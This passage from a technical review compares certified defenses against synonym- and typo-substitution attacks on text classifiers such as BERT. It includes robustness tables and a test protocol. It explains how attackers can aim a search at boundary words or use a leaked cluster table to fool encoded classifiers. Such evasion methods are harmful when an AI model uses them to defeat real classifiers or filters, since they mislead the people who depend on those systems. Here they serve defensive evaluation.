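Each boundary word that can reach two codes doubles the number of encodings. Thirteen such words give 2¹³ = 8,192 encodings and fourteen give 16,384, so a designer limited to 10,000 runs per text can handle at most thirteen. If each boundary word can reach three codes, nine words already give 19,683 encodings.

Long texts are therefore the hardest to check. Suppose one word in five is a boundary word with two codes. A 20-word sentence has four boundary words and 16 possible encodings. A 200-word review has 40 boundary words and about 1.1 trillion possible encodings, which would take 35 years to check at 1,000 runs per second.

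Jia and colleagues found that IMDB reviews have a median of 10³¹ variants under their rules, and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A review has fewer encodings than variants, but it can still have many. Each word has at most nine choices, so a review with 10³¹ variants has at least 33 words that an attacker can replace. If fourteen of them are boundary words, the review has more than 10,000 encodings.

The designer can stop checking a text as soon as g makes a mistake, so texts that fail are often quick to check, while texts that pass require checking the whole list. If a list is too long, the designer can use bounds for that text or count it as an error, in which case the resulting figure is a certified accuracy.

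Exact checking takes much more computation without an encoder. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) ran ordinary classifiers on every variant of each test sentence that an attacker could make with at most a few swaps. The table gives the most runs needed for any sentence in SST, which contains film-review sentences like those in SST-2.

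| Allowed change | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Replace a character with a neighboring key | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |

The check became infeasible at six word swaps or four character swaps. With an encoder, it can cover an attacker who swaps every word, because only swaps that change a word's code add computation.

Their results also show why an exact figure is useful. One network, trained on attacked examples, kept 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose which characters to change, up to three per sentence. When Huang and colleagues tried every possible change, the same network was right on only 25.8% of sentences. The gap was much smaller for synonyms, 76.8% against 74.6%, but HotFlip still missed some simple swaps. In a sentence about a romp that Hollywood "too rarely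 provides", changing "provides" to "gives" turned the prediction from positive to negative.

### RobEn's exact results for typos

Jones and colleagues ran this kind of check on six language tasks, with typos instead of synonyms. Their attacker could make one typo per word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or swapping two neighboring ones, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under these rules, and the reviews in SST-2 have about 10⁹⁷ on average.

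The encodings were few enough to check, with fewer than nine for most inputs on SST-2 and RTE. Jones and colleagues count an input as an error if it has more than 10,000 encodings, but only about one in 11,000 test inputs (0.009%) exceeded this cap, so it hardly affects the results. The table gives the figures for BERT with RobEn's balanced clusters and for BERT with the typo corrector of Pruthi and colleagues.

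| Task | Inputs with a single encoding | RobEn, robust accuracy | Points below RobEn's clean accuracy | Typo corrector, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 65.6% | 80.7% | 2.4 | 53.2% |
| QQP | 62.7% | 81.4% | 3.6 | 52.0% |
| MRPC | 50.0% | 80.9% | 2.9 | 30.1% |
| QNLI | 36.6% | 71.9% | 4.7 | 32.3% |
| MNLI | 35.4% | 62.8% | 6.3 | 23.0% |
| RTE | 25.2% | 49.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% |
| Average | 45.9% | 71.3% | 4.8 | 35.3% |

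Inputs with a single encoding can't contribute to the gap between clean and robust accuracy, and the gap is generally wider on tasks where fewer inputs have only one. Most inputs with several encodings are also safe from typos. On SST-2, the whole 2.4-point gap comes from the 34.4% of inputs with more than one encoding, so typos could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one for about 7% of those inputs. On RTE, the figure is about 13%.

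The RTE results also show that a guarantee can be of very little use. RobEn's robust accuracy on RTE is 49.8%. A classifier that always gave the more common of the two answers would be right at least 50% of the time, and no typo could change its output.

RobEn's 71.3% average is robust accuracy, while the corrector's 35.3% is the accuracy that remained after a limited search, which kept five candidate texts at a time and tried only a handful of typos per word. The corrector's true robust accuracy is probably below 35.3%, so the 36-point difference probably understates RobEn's advantage against typos.

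Jones and colleagues also compare RobEn's 80.7% on SST-2 with a robust accuracy of 74.9% that they attribute to Huang and colleagues, for an attacker limited to three character replacements. The 74.9% appears to be the wrong figure. In Huang and colleagues' paper, it is the HotFlip result of the network that scored 25.8% in the exhaustive check. The network they trained for guarantees scored 73.1% in that check, so the correct comparison is slightly better for RobEn.

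With one code per connected component, more inputs had a single encoding, 61.9% on average. The rest did not because RobEn's clusters cover only its vocabulary, and a typo in an unknown word can make that word look like a misspelling of a known one. A synonym encoder with one code per component would give every text a single encoding if its attacker could swap only words in the vocabulary.

These results don't predict how many encodings a text would have under synonym swaps, because they depend on how often common English words share typos. Five of the six tasks also use single sentences or pairs of sentences, and RTE, which has longer premises, has the smallest share of inputs with a single encoding. Wang and colleagues report SEM's accuracy under attack but do not count boundary words or reachable encodings.

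### Attackers who can change only a few words

An attacker may want to change as few words as possible, to avoid making the text look odd. The number of swaps needed to reach an encoding is the number of positions where it differs from the original text's encoding. In the table for "b a c", an attacker limited to one swap can reach every encoding except "d a a".

Jones and colleagues computed RobEn's robust accuracy against typos while varying how many words the attacker could change. Averaged over the six tasks, it fell from the clean accuracy at zero words to its lowest value at four, and stayed there when the attacker could change more.

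The small number of encodings explains much of this result. Each position that can reach more than one code at least doubles the number of encodings, so an input with fewer than nine has at most three such positions, and changing any other word doesn't help an attacker. With synonyms, a long review could have dozens of boundary words, so four swaps might do much less damage than the worst case.

A limit on the number of swaps also shortens the list. With 40 two-way boundary words and at most four swaps, the number of encodings is

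1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 + 91,390 = 102,091,

instead of 1.1 trillion. This is still too many for a cap of 10,000, but 20 such boundary words would give 6,196. The guarantee then covers only attackers who respect the limit.

### Checking a text that may already be altered

Researchers who measure robust accuracy have the original test texts and can list everything an attacker could turn them into. A deployed classifier receives only the final text, which an attacker may already have changed. A check of that text may or may not cover the original, depending on the synonym relation.

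If the relation is an equivalence relation, the designer gets the same set of variants from the original text x as from the altered text x′. Each word of x′ is interchangeable with the corresponding word of x, so the two words have the same substitutes, and B(x′) = B(x). If the classifier gives one answer throughout B(x′), it gives that answer for x and all its other variants.

RobEn's encoding for scrambled letters works this way, giving strings such as "perturbation" and "peabreuottin" the same code. Any string produced by scrambling a word twice can also be produced by scrambling it once, so each word's substitution set is its entire cluster, even for strings outside the vocabulary. The encoding's average robust accuracy therefore equals its average clean accuracy, 81.4%.

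Lists of the k nearest words don't have this property. In the earlier example with k = 2, the list for "sublime" is "excellent" and "superb", but the lists for "excellent", "superb" and "great" contain only words from those three. Suppose those three words form a cluster and "sublime" is alone in another. An attacker changes "a sublime film" to "a superb film". "Superb" is not a boundary word, so the check finds a single encoding and reports that no allowed swap can change the prediction. This is true of the text the classifier received, but the original had a different encoding, so its prediction may have been different.

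A distance cutoff without the limit k is an intermediate case. The synonym relation is symmetric, as Ye and colleagues assume in their certificate, so the original text is always among the variants of the altered text. Checking the altered text therefore covers the original, but it may miss other variants of the original, which can be two steps away from the altered text.

| Synonym relation | Check of the altered text covers the original | It covers all variants of the original |
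|---|---|---|
| Equivalence relation | Yes | Yes |
| Distance cutoff only | Yes | Not always |
| k nearest words | Not always | Not always |

A designer who uses k-nearest lists can repair the check by reversing them. The reversed list for a received word contains every word that the attacker could have turned into it. For "excellent", the list is "sublime", "superb", "great" and "excellent" itself. If the classifier gives the same answer for every text made from the reversed lists, that answer matches its prediction for the original text. Reversed lists can be much longer than k, because a word may be among the nearest neighbors of many others. This problem is still relevant because Bouri and colleagues (2026) also build their synonym sets from the k nearest neighbors within a set distance.

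### What the code must get right

A working program can break the conditions for in-cluster invariance in several ways.

A program might leave words outside its vocabulary unchanged. Pruthi and colleagues compared two ways for their typo corrector to handle a word it didn't recognize, which were to pass it on or to replace it with a neutral word such as "a". For networks that read spelling, passing words on produced about 30 distinct outputs per 100 altered sentences, and using the neutral word produced 11. Under an attack that edited one character, a BERT sentiment classifier was 68.0% accurate when unknown words were passed on and 75.0% accurate when they were replaced. In a synonym encoder, unknown words that pass through act as extra codes. The list of encodings is still exact if it includes them, but it gets longer.

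If the encoder treats "Film" and "film" as different strings, an attacker can change a word's code by changing its capitalization. Converting all text to lowercase before encoding prevents this.

Swapping synonyms doesn't change the number of words but can change the number of characters. BERT accepts a limited amount of text, so some programs shorten long reviews before classifying them. If a program cuts the original text at a fixed number of characters, replacing "film" with "picture" near the beginning can push a word off the end. The program therefore has to encode the text before cutting it.

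The network may also receive information such as a review's date or its author's name. This doesn't affect the proof if the attacker can't change it. But a readability or spam score computed from the original text does affect the proof, because a synonym swap can change the score.

BERT splits uncommon words into shorter pieces, so two synonyms can become different numbers of pieces. The encoder must therefore replace whole words before BERT splits them. Every word in a cluster then becomes the same representative, which BERT splits into the same pieces. If the program split the words first, the encoder would have to look up fragments that belong to no synonym list. If "first-rate" is an allowed substitute for "excellent", the program must also treat it as one word, or the words in the two texts will no longer correspond one to one.

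The function g must always return the same label for the same input. A large language model that picks its answer partly at random can label two identical encodings differently, so the designer has to turn the randomness off.

Using neighboring words to choose a word's code can make the codes more accurate but loses the guarantee. For example, an encoder might give "recommend" the code "praise" if "highly" appears next to it, and "advise" otherwise. If an attacker changes "I highly recommend it" to "I strongly recommend it", the code of "recommend" changes from "praise" to "advise", even if "highly" and "strongly" share a code.

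Listing the possible encodings also fails when the encoder reads the whole sentence, because the choices at different positions are no longer independent. For "b a c", a designer with a word-by-word encoder looks up the codes of 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 substitutes and combines them. With a whole-sentence encoder, the designer has to encode all 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 variants. For typos in an SST-2 review, there would be about 10⁹⁷ variants to encode.

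The check is more feasible for an encoder that reads only a few neighbors of each word. The designer can try every combination of words within the window, collect the possible codes for the middle word, and check all sequences of these codes. Some of these sequences may be impossible because neighboring windows overlap, so the check can reject a safe text but never approves an unsafe one. The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the window. With nine choices per word, a window of three words has 729 combinations, and a window of thirteen words, the size that Jia and colleagues use in their language-model check, has about 2.5 trillion.

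Jones and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between context and robust encodings, and consider stable encodings that use context promising for future work. The proof already holds if a fixed word-by-word encoder comes first and the step that uses context receives only its codes, because that step is then part of g. The context step can use the codes around "recommend" to work out which sense is likely, but it can't recover any distinction that the encoder has removed.

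## Testing with substitutions that leave the cluster

Researchers can list every reachable encoding of a short text, but a long review can have far too many. For those reviews, they have to attack the encoded classifier and see which predictions change.

Swapping words within a cluster doesn't change g(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)). So if an attacker turns x into x′ and f(x′) ≠ f(x), either the attacker replaced a word with one from another cluster, meaning π(x′ᵢ) ≠ π(xᵢ) for at least one position i, or the program doesn't compute this function because of a bug, such as cutting a review before encoding it.

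The same reasoning helps to diagnose a successful attack. Suppose an attacker changes "superb movie, thin plot" to "outstanding picture, flimsy plot", and the prediction flips. "Superb" and "outstanding" share a code, and so do "movie" and "picture", so undoing those two swaps should not change the prediction. If the program still gets "superb movie, flimsy plot" wrong, replacing "thin" with "flimsy" caused the flip. If it gets it right, the program has a bug.

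If the program is correct, the accuracy lost under attack measures only the gaps in the clustering. This holds only if clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are computed on the same inputs, and published results often use different ones.

### SEM's own attack tests

Wang and colleagues attacked their SEM networks with PWWS and two other search algorithms. The greedy search (GSA) repeatedly makes whichever single swap most lowers the network's confidence in the correct category. The genetic attack (GA) keeps a population of altered texts, changes random words in them and combines the best ones. All three used synonyms from counter-fitted vectors.

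| Dataset | Network with SEM | Clean | GSA | PWWS | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 86.8% | 66.4% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 86.8% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| IMDB | Bidirectional LSTM | 87.6% | 73.1% | 76.1% | 71.6% |
| IMDB | BERT | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| AG News | CNN | 89.7% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| AG News | LSTM | 90.9% | 85.5% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| AG News | Bidirectional LSTM | 91.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
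| AG News | BERT | 94.1% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 65.8% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 59.2% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 69.0% | 48.6% | 54.9% | 66.2% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Bidirectional LSTM | 70.2% | 53.4% | 57.2% | 63.2% |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 76.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 66.4% |

SEM blocked most of the damage from these attacks, which left the ordinary CNN and recurrent networks with between 1.8% and 13.3% accuracy on IMDB. But the CNN with SEM still lost 15 to 20 points, which shows that the attackers found many harmful swaps between clusters.

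BERT lost only 0.2 points on IMDB, which is surprising. SEM builds its encoder from the vocabulary and the dataset, without regard to the network behind it, so the attackers should have had much the same boundary words to exploit as they had against the CNN. BERT may cope better when a word's code changes, but later tests found it much less robust.

The number of texts behind these figures is also unclear. Wang and colleagues describe sampling 200 correctly classified texts for each model. With 200 texts, every accuracy must be a multiple of 0.5%, but 71.1% would require 142.2 correct answers. All the AG News figures under attack are multiples of 0.5%, but most of those for IMDB and Yahoo! Answers are not. The PWWS figures for SEM's CNN and recurrent networks on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers also appear in the 2019 preprint, while those for AG News changed before the final version. The older figures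 may come from a larger sample or from an average over several runs.

The accuracy before the attack is unclear too. If all 200 texts were correctly classified, it would be 100%, and the AG News CNN would have lost 20 points instead of about 10. The transfer test, described next, suggests that the samples included some texts that the SEM networks misclassified even before the attack.

Samples this small can shift the results by several points on their own. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) also attacked 200 sampled texts per dataset in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*. They give two clean accuracies (before any word swaps) for the same ordinary CNN on AG News, 92.3% and 87.5%. The first matches the figure in the SEM paper, and the second, almost five points lower, is presumably the accuracy on the 200 texts.

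### Attacks carried over from other networks

In the transfer test, Wang and colleagues altered AG News stories to fool one ordinary network, then gave the altered stories to other networks. This represents an attacker who can't query the target. Stories altered with PWWS to fool one type of recurrent network cut the other type's accuracy to 67.5%. The accuracy of the SEM networks stayed between 86.5% and 91.5% on every set of altered stories.

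SEM's CNN scored 87.0% on 11 of the 12 sets. This is probably its accuracy on the unaltered sample, in which case the transferred attacks had almost no effect. It scored 80.0% to 80.5% when attacked directly. Transferred attacks choose swaps to fool a network that distinguishes every word. The encoder cancels some of these swaps by mapping both words to the same one, and the rest are not the ones that would most reduce the encoded network's accuracy.

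The test provides little evidence about whether SEM protects BERT. Ordinary BERT scored 90.5% to 93.5% on stories altered to fool the other networks, so there was hardly any damage for SEM to prevent.

### The later, lower figures

Yang, Wang and He (2022), who had all worked on SEM, tested it again as a baseline for a new defense in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked 1,000 random test texts per dataset and allowed up to eight synonyms per word. They added the PSO search and a hard-label attack (HLA), which uses only the predicted category, not the network's confidence. Yelp-5 contains reviews rated from one to five stars.

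| Dataset | Network with SEM | Clean | PWWS | GA | PSO | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 87.6% | 62.2% | 63.5% | 61.5% | 70.5% |
| IMDB | Bidirectional LSTM | 86.8% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 62.2% | 70.8% |
| IMDB | BERT | 89.9% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 75.2% |
| Yelp-5 | CNN | 60.1% | 34.9% | 33.8% | 32.4% | 37.2% |
| Yelp-5 | Bidirectional LSTM | 61.9% | 35.5% | 34.3% | 33.7% | 37.6% |
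| Yelp-5 | BERT | 63.7% | 39.9% | 37.0% | 36.9% | 39.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 70.1% | 53.8% | 52.4% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Bidirectional LSTM | 72.3% | 57.0% | 56.1% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers | BERT | 75.6% | 64.6% | 62.0% | 61.9% | 63.6% |

The CNN lost up to 26 points on IMDB, so about 30% of the reviews it normally gets right had a variant that fooled it. Clean accuracy was measured on the full test set and accuracy under attack on a sample of 1,000, but chance differences in the sample would explain only about three points of the drop. BERT, which had seemed almost immune, lost 18 to 21 points under the PWWS, GA and PSO attacks.

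Yang and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the length of the attackers' lists, which they give as four synonyms per word in the SEM paper and eight in their own tests. This is plausible because SEM's encoder used lists of ten, so an attacker limited to a word's four nearest neighbors would often have stayed inside that word's cluster. The next four neighbors are more likely to have another code. If the attackers in the SEM paper did use four synonyms per word, then SEM's best setting, k = 10, did not simply match the length of their lists.

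Yang and colleagues used the same synonym definition in all their experiments, apparently including SEM's encoder. Successful attacks therefore mostly swapped words that SEM's own lists treat as synonyms but its clusters separate. For example, "substantial" belongs to two groups of synonyms with different meanings, but SEM can give it the code of only one, so swapping it for a word from the other group changes the code.

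SEM did worst on Yelp-5, where PSO fooled the CNN on 46% of the reviews it normally gets right, compared with 26% of the texts in Yahoo! Answers. This may be because reviews with neighboring star ratings often differ only in how strong the praise is, so changing one code can move the predicted rating from four stars to five.

Yang and colleagues propose Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), a defense that trains word vectors instead of merging words. It pulls each word's vector toward those of its synonyms and pushes it away from those of randomly chosen words, so a boundary word can stay fairly close to both of its groups. After training, "substantial" was on average 0.0004 from the words in one group, 3.85 from those in the other, and 6.69 from an unrelated group. Clean accuracy was lowest without the push. Yang and colleagues attribute this to words with several senses, which pull together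 all the words connected to them, much as giving each component one code would.

With FTML, the IMDB CNN scored 88.1% on unaltered reviews and at least 81.1% under PWWS, GA and PSO. This suggests that much of SEM's loss comes from forcing boundary words into a single cluster. But FTML makes the vectors of synonyms similar, not identical, so a swap can still change the classifier's output, and a better search might find more harmful swaps.

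### One measurement in three papers

Bouri and Saoud list SEM's accuracy on the IMDB CNN as 87.6% on clean text, 62.2% under PWWS, 63.5% under GA and 61.5% under PSO. Bouri and colleagues give the same figures in 2026. Both papers include 16 figures for SEM, covering two datasets and two networks, and all 16 match those of Yang and colleagues to the decimal place. Both papers very likely copied them, because new attacks on a new random sample would almost certainly have produced slightly different figures. The three papers therefore contain one measurement of SEM, which probably comes from the 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues.

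The copying matters because the papers describe the attacks differently. Bouri and Saoud name the usual synonym sources: WordNet for PWWS, counter-fitted vectors for GA and HowNet for PSO. Yang and colleagues describe a single list from counter-fitted vectors for all their experiments. If that description is right, the 62.2% and 61.5% do not measure how SEM holds up against WordNet or HowNet synonyms. All three search algorithms used the same list, which may be why their results differ by only two points.

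The rows for Bouri and Saoud's own method may well come from attacks that did use the three different sources. Their table would then compare defenses tested against different attacks.

### Why a guarantee does not carry over to another synonym source

A guarantee built on one synonym source has a gap wherever another source offers a substitute with a different code.

Even if few words have a substitute outside their cluster, a long text is likely to contain at least one that does. Suppose that 99% of the words in running text have no such substitute in the second source and that the words are independent. A 20-word sentence then has an 82% chance of containing no word with such a substitute, but a 200-word review has only a 13% chance.

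Some HowNet substitutes are so far from the original word that no reasonable encoder would merge them. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) includes a hostile film review altered with such substitutes. In the altered version, the reviewer calls the film a "stupid snapshot" and would rather be beaten than "watch this polka ever again", and the classifier labels the review positive. A person can still tell that the review is negative, so the classifier is wrong. But merging "polka" with "movie" would be a poor fix, because it would also make the classifier worse on texts about dancing.

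Bouri and Saoud criticize most certified defenses for assuming access to the attacker's synonym set, which real attackers can choose freely. The same criticism applies to a synonym encoder.

### A test protocol

A test of a synonym encoder should begin with an attack that replaces random words in every test text with others from the same cluster. The tester then counts the predictions that change. The count should be zero. Any other result points to a bug, which the tester should fix before running a stronger attack.

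The real attack should then target the complete classifier and use the table of clusters, since a defense that depends on keeping its table secret fails once the table leaks. The gradient attack of Wang, Yang and colleagues shows how an attacker can use it. Their attack estimates the effect of replacing the word wᵢ with ŵ from the gradient ∇ of the network's error with respect to the vector at that position:

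score(ŵ) = (v(ŵ) − v(wᵢ)) · ∇,

where v(w) is the vector of the word w. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every word, so the attack doesn't need a separate run for each candidate, and it is about 20 times faster than earlier attacks. The encoded network receives the vectors of codes, so the attacker should use

score(ŵ) = (v(π(ŵ)) − v(π(wᵢ))) · ∇.

If ŵ and wᵢ share a code, the score is exactly zero, and the attack skips the swap. An attacker who used the original formula could waste swaps that the encoder undoes, which matters because this attack may replace at most 25% of the words.

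Searching boundary words first saves work for the other algorithms too. Suppose a 200-word review has eight substitutes for each word, and 40 of the words can each reach one other code. A greedy search that doesn't use the clusters tries 1,600 swaps at its first step, though only 40 different changes are possible. A genetic attack that picks words at random wastes four out of five of its changes on words whose code can't change. With the same limit on computing time, an attacker who knows the clusters can search much further, so the accuracy measured under attack is a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy.

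The tester should next repeat the attack with other synonym sources, changing only the source. The tester should report results for counter-fitted vectors, WordNet and HowNet in separate columns, because an average would depend on how many swaps each source offers. A test with the designer's own list measures how much the defense loses when clustering splits up synonyms, and tests with the other lists measure how much the designer's list left out.

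Some substitutes get around the encoder in other ways, and each needs its own remedy, so the tester should count them separately.

| Kind of substitute | Example | Why the code may change | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known word in another cluster | "thin" → "flimsy" | The clustering separates the two words | Merge the clusters |
| Word outside the vocabulary | "smelly" → "malodorous" | The encoder has no entry for the new word | Add the word to the table |
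| Other form of the same word | "recommend" → "recommends" | The two forms may have different codes | Give all forms the same code |
| Misspelled synonym | "good" → "excelent" | The typo may not be in the table | Correct the spelling or use a typo encoder |
| Phrase | "excellent" → "out of this world" | The words no longer line up one to one | Treat the phrase as one word, if the designer has listed it |

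Words outside the vocabulary are especially worth testing. FTML cannot pull together words that BERT splits into pieces, so Yang and colleagues added common words from the dataset to the vocabulary. Under the PWWS attack on IMDB, BERT scored 81.2% when the vocabulary covered the 50,000 most common words, but 64.7% when it covered only 30,000. Although FTML is not an encoder, an encoder with too small a table would be similarly vulnerable.

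Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack should be measured on the same texts, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Bouri and colleagues report clean accuracy on the full test set but attack only texts the network already classifies correctly. One of their own CNNs therefore has a clean accuracy of 79.4% and an accuracy under PSO of 92.3%, which would be impossible on the same inputs. Multiplying the two gives an accuracy under attack of about 73% on all reviews. SEM's 61.5% in the same column comes from a random sample that was not restricted to correctly classified reviews, so it should be compared with 73% rather than 92.3%.

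### Replacing words with random synonyms

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, also rewrite the text before the network reads it, but without a fixed table. They argue that an altered text can still have an encoding that the network handles badly, because SEM trains the network on only one version of each text. Their method, Random Substitution Encoding (RSE), trains the network on many versions.

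Each time a training text is used, RSE picks a substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum, chooses words at random to match that rate, and replaces each with a random synonym. The label stays the same. When the classifier is in use, RSE rewrites every text by the same random procedure, and the network classifies the rewritten text.

Random rewriting gives up exact invariance. "Movie" may become "film" in one run and "picture" in the next, so the network can give different answers for the same text. SAFER votes over many random copies, which makes a statistical guarantee possible, but Wang and Wang describe a single random rewriting per prediction and prove no guarantee.

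Wang and Wang attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset with PWWS. The table shows their results beside SEM's figures, which they took from its preprint because SEM's code was not yet public.

| Dataset | Network | RSE, clean | RSE, PWWS | SEM, clean | SEM, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 87.8% | 81.2% | 86.8% | 71.1% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 87.0% | 82.2% | 86.8% | 77.3% |
| AG News | CNN | 94.8% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 67.6% |
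| AG News | LSTM | 92.9% | 84.2% | 90.9% | 85.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 70.1% | 62.6% | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 72.1% | 64.3% | 69.0% | 54.9% |

RSE has higher accuracy than SEM in almost every row, but the two methods probably did not face equally strong attacks. On IMDB, PWWS reduced the accuracy of Wang and Wang's ordinary CNN to 13.5% and their ordinary LSTM to 26.3%, compared with 4.4% and 2.2% in the SEM paper. The largest gap in the table, 22 points for the AG News CNN, shrinks to about 9 if we use the 80.5% reported in the final version of the SEM paper.

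Randomness also makes accuracy under attack harder to interpret. With RSE, the network's confidence depends on both the swap and the random rewriting, which changes from run to run, so PWWS may rank the swaps badly and miss harmful ones. This would make RSE look more robust than it is.

Repeated attempts have the opposite effect, making RSE look weaker than it is. Suppose the classifier gives the right answer for an altered text in 95% of runs. An attacker who submits the text 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, though the chance on each attempt is 5%. With a fixed encoder, the classifier gives the same answer every time. In a fair test of RSE, the attacker would average the classifier's confidence over many rewritings before choosing each swap. The tester would then run each finished text many times and report how often the classifier is wrong.

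## Choosing between synonym encoding and other certificates

When a long review has too many boundary words to check every encoding, a designer can use certificates that don't require clusters. These work with the attacker's full set of substitutes for each word. They either bound the network's output over every combination of substitutes, or run the classifier on random variants of the text and derive a guarantee from its predictions.

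### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number inside a network with a range that is certain to contain it, whichever words the attacker picks. Jia and colleagues begin with the word vectors. For each position i in the text, they draw the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the words allowed there. In coordinate j, the box runs from

ℓᵢⱼ = min v(w)ⱼ to uᵢⱼ = max v(w)ⱼ,

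where w ranges over the substitution set at position i.

As an invented example, suppose that word vectors have only two coordinates, the text is the single word "good", and the attacker may replace it with "fine" or "great". The network has one layer, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and it labels the text positive if the result is above 0. The table shows two possible versions of this layer.

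| Word | Vector | Layer A: v₁ + 0.5v₂ − 1 | Layer B: v₁ + v₂ − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | (1, 3) | 1.5 | 1 |
| good | (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| great | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 1 |

Both coordinates range from 1 to 3, so the box is a square with corners at (1, 1) and (3, 3). For a layer with weights a and constant b, the lowest and highest outputs over the box are μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = Σⱼ aⱼ(ℓⱼ + uⱼ)/2 + b and r = Σⱼ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − ℓⱼ)/2.

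For layer A, μ = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and r = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the output lies between 0.5 and 3.5. The whole range is above 0, which proves that no swap can change the label. For layer B, μ = 1 and r = 2, so the range is −1 to 3 and the proof fails, even though all three words score exactly 1. The −1 comes from the corner (1, 1), where both coordinates take their lowest values. This corner is in the box, but it is not the vector of any of the words.

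IBP computes a range that contains every output the attacker can produce, so it never certifies an unsafe text, though it can reject a safe one.

Huang and colleagues avoid the error in this example by passing each allowed word through the first layer separately and taking the smallest and largest results. Layer B gives 1 for every word, so the range is just 1. To cover up to δ swaps per text, their method multiplies each single swap's distance from the original vector by δ, which again brings in points that match no real text.

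In a deeper network, each layer's ranges become the next layer's input. If a function never decreases, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, IBP applies it to the two ends of the range. When a network multiplies two uncertain numbers, as recurrent networks do, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest of the four products of the ends. The ranges become increasingly wider than necessary from layer to layer because IBP treats the numbers in a layer as if they could vary independently. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 1 and 3, their difference is always 0, but IBP gives it the range −2 to 2.

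For this reason, IBP works best on shallow networks. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), it gave no usable result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with depth. It also needs one fixed vector per word and so, as Ye and colleagues point out, doesn't apply to networks that read characters or pieces of words.

### Why IBP doesn't need clusters

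IBP uses a separate box for each position, so the substitution sets can overlap without being equal. For example, the box for "recommend" can contain both "commend" and "urge", while the box for "commend" does not contain "urge".

The four-word chain, with synonym pairs a–b, b–c and c–d, shows the advantage of this. Put a, b, c and d at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and let every text be one word. As before, a and b are always positive, c and d are always negative, and a and d make up 40% and 30% of the texts. Suppose the network classifies words below 1.5 as positive. The box for a runs from 0 to 1 and the box for d from 2 to 3, so IBP certifies both. The boxes for b (0 to 2) and c (1 to 3) cross 1.5, so it certifies neither. Certified accuracy is 70%, the same as the robust accuracy of an encoder with the clusters {a, b} and {c, d}. But the network with IBP still represents a and b differently,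 and likewise c and d, which would help if another task depended on the difference.

### Training a network that IBP can certify

Networks trained in the ordinary way get almost no certificates. Jia and colleagues compared three ways of training a CNN on IMDB and tested each on 1,000 reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
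| With four random synonym variants added per text | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

In the middle row, robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, because either the bounds are loose or the attack is weak. IBP training shrinks this range to less than one percentage point.

IBP training minimizes

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss under attack,

where κ sets the weight of robustness. The training starts with boxes of size zero and widens them gradually. Using full-sized boxes from the start cost the CNN 5 points of certified accuracy. The network also learns a transformation of the word vectors that makes synonyms fit tightly into a box. Without it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

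Training takes two to four times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over three hours for the genetic attack. The main disadvantage is that clean accuracy falls from 89% to 81%. Recurrent networks also do worse than CNNs, with a certified accuracy of 63.0%.

### IBP and SEM under the same attacks

Wang and colleagues compared SEM, their synonym encoder, with an IBP baseline and attacked both with the greedy search, PWWS and the genetic attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks because this is the tightest upper limit on robust accuracy.

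| Dataset | Network | IBP, clean | IBP, lowest under attack | SEM, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 78.6% | 71.5% | 66.4% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 79.5% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
| IMDB | Bidirectional LSTM | 78.2% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| AG News | CNN | 89.4% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| AG News | LSTM | 86.3% | 76.5% | 85.0% |
| AG News | Bidirectional LSTM | 89.1% | 75.5% | 87.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 64.2% | 61.0% | 49.4% |
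| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Bidirectional LSTM | 59.0% | 38.5% | 53.4% |

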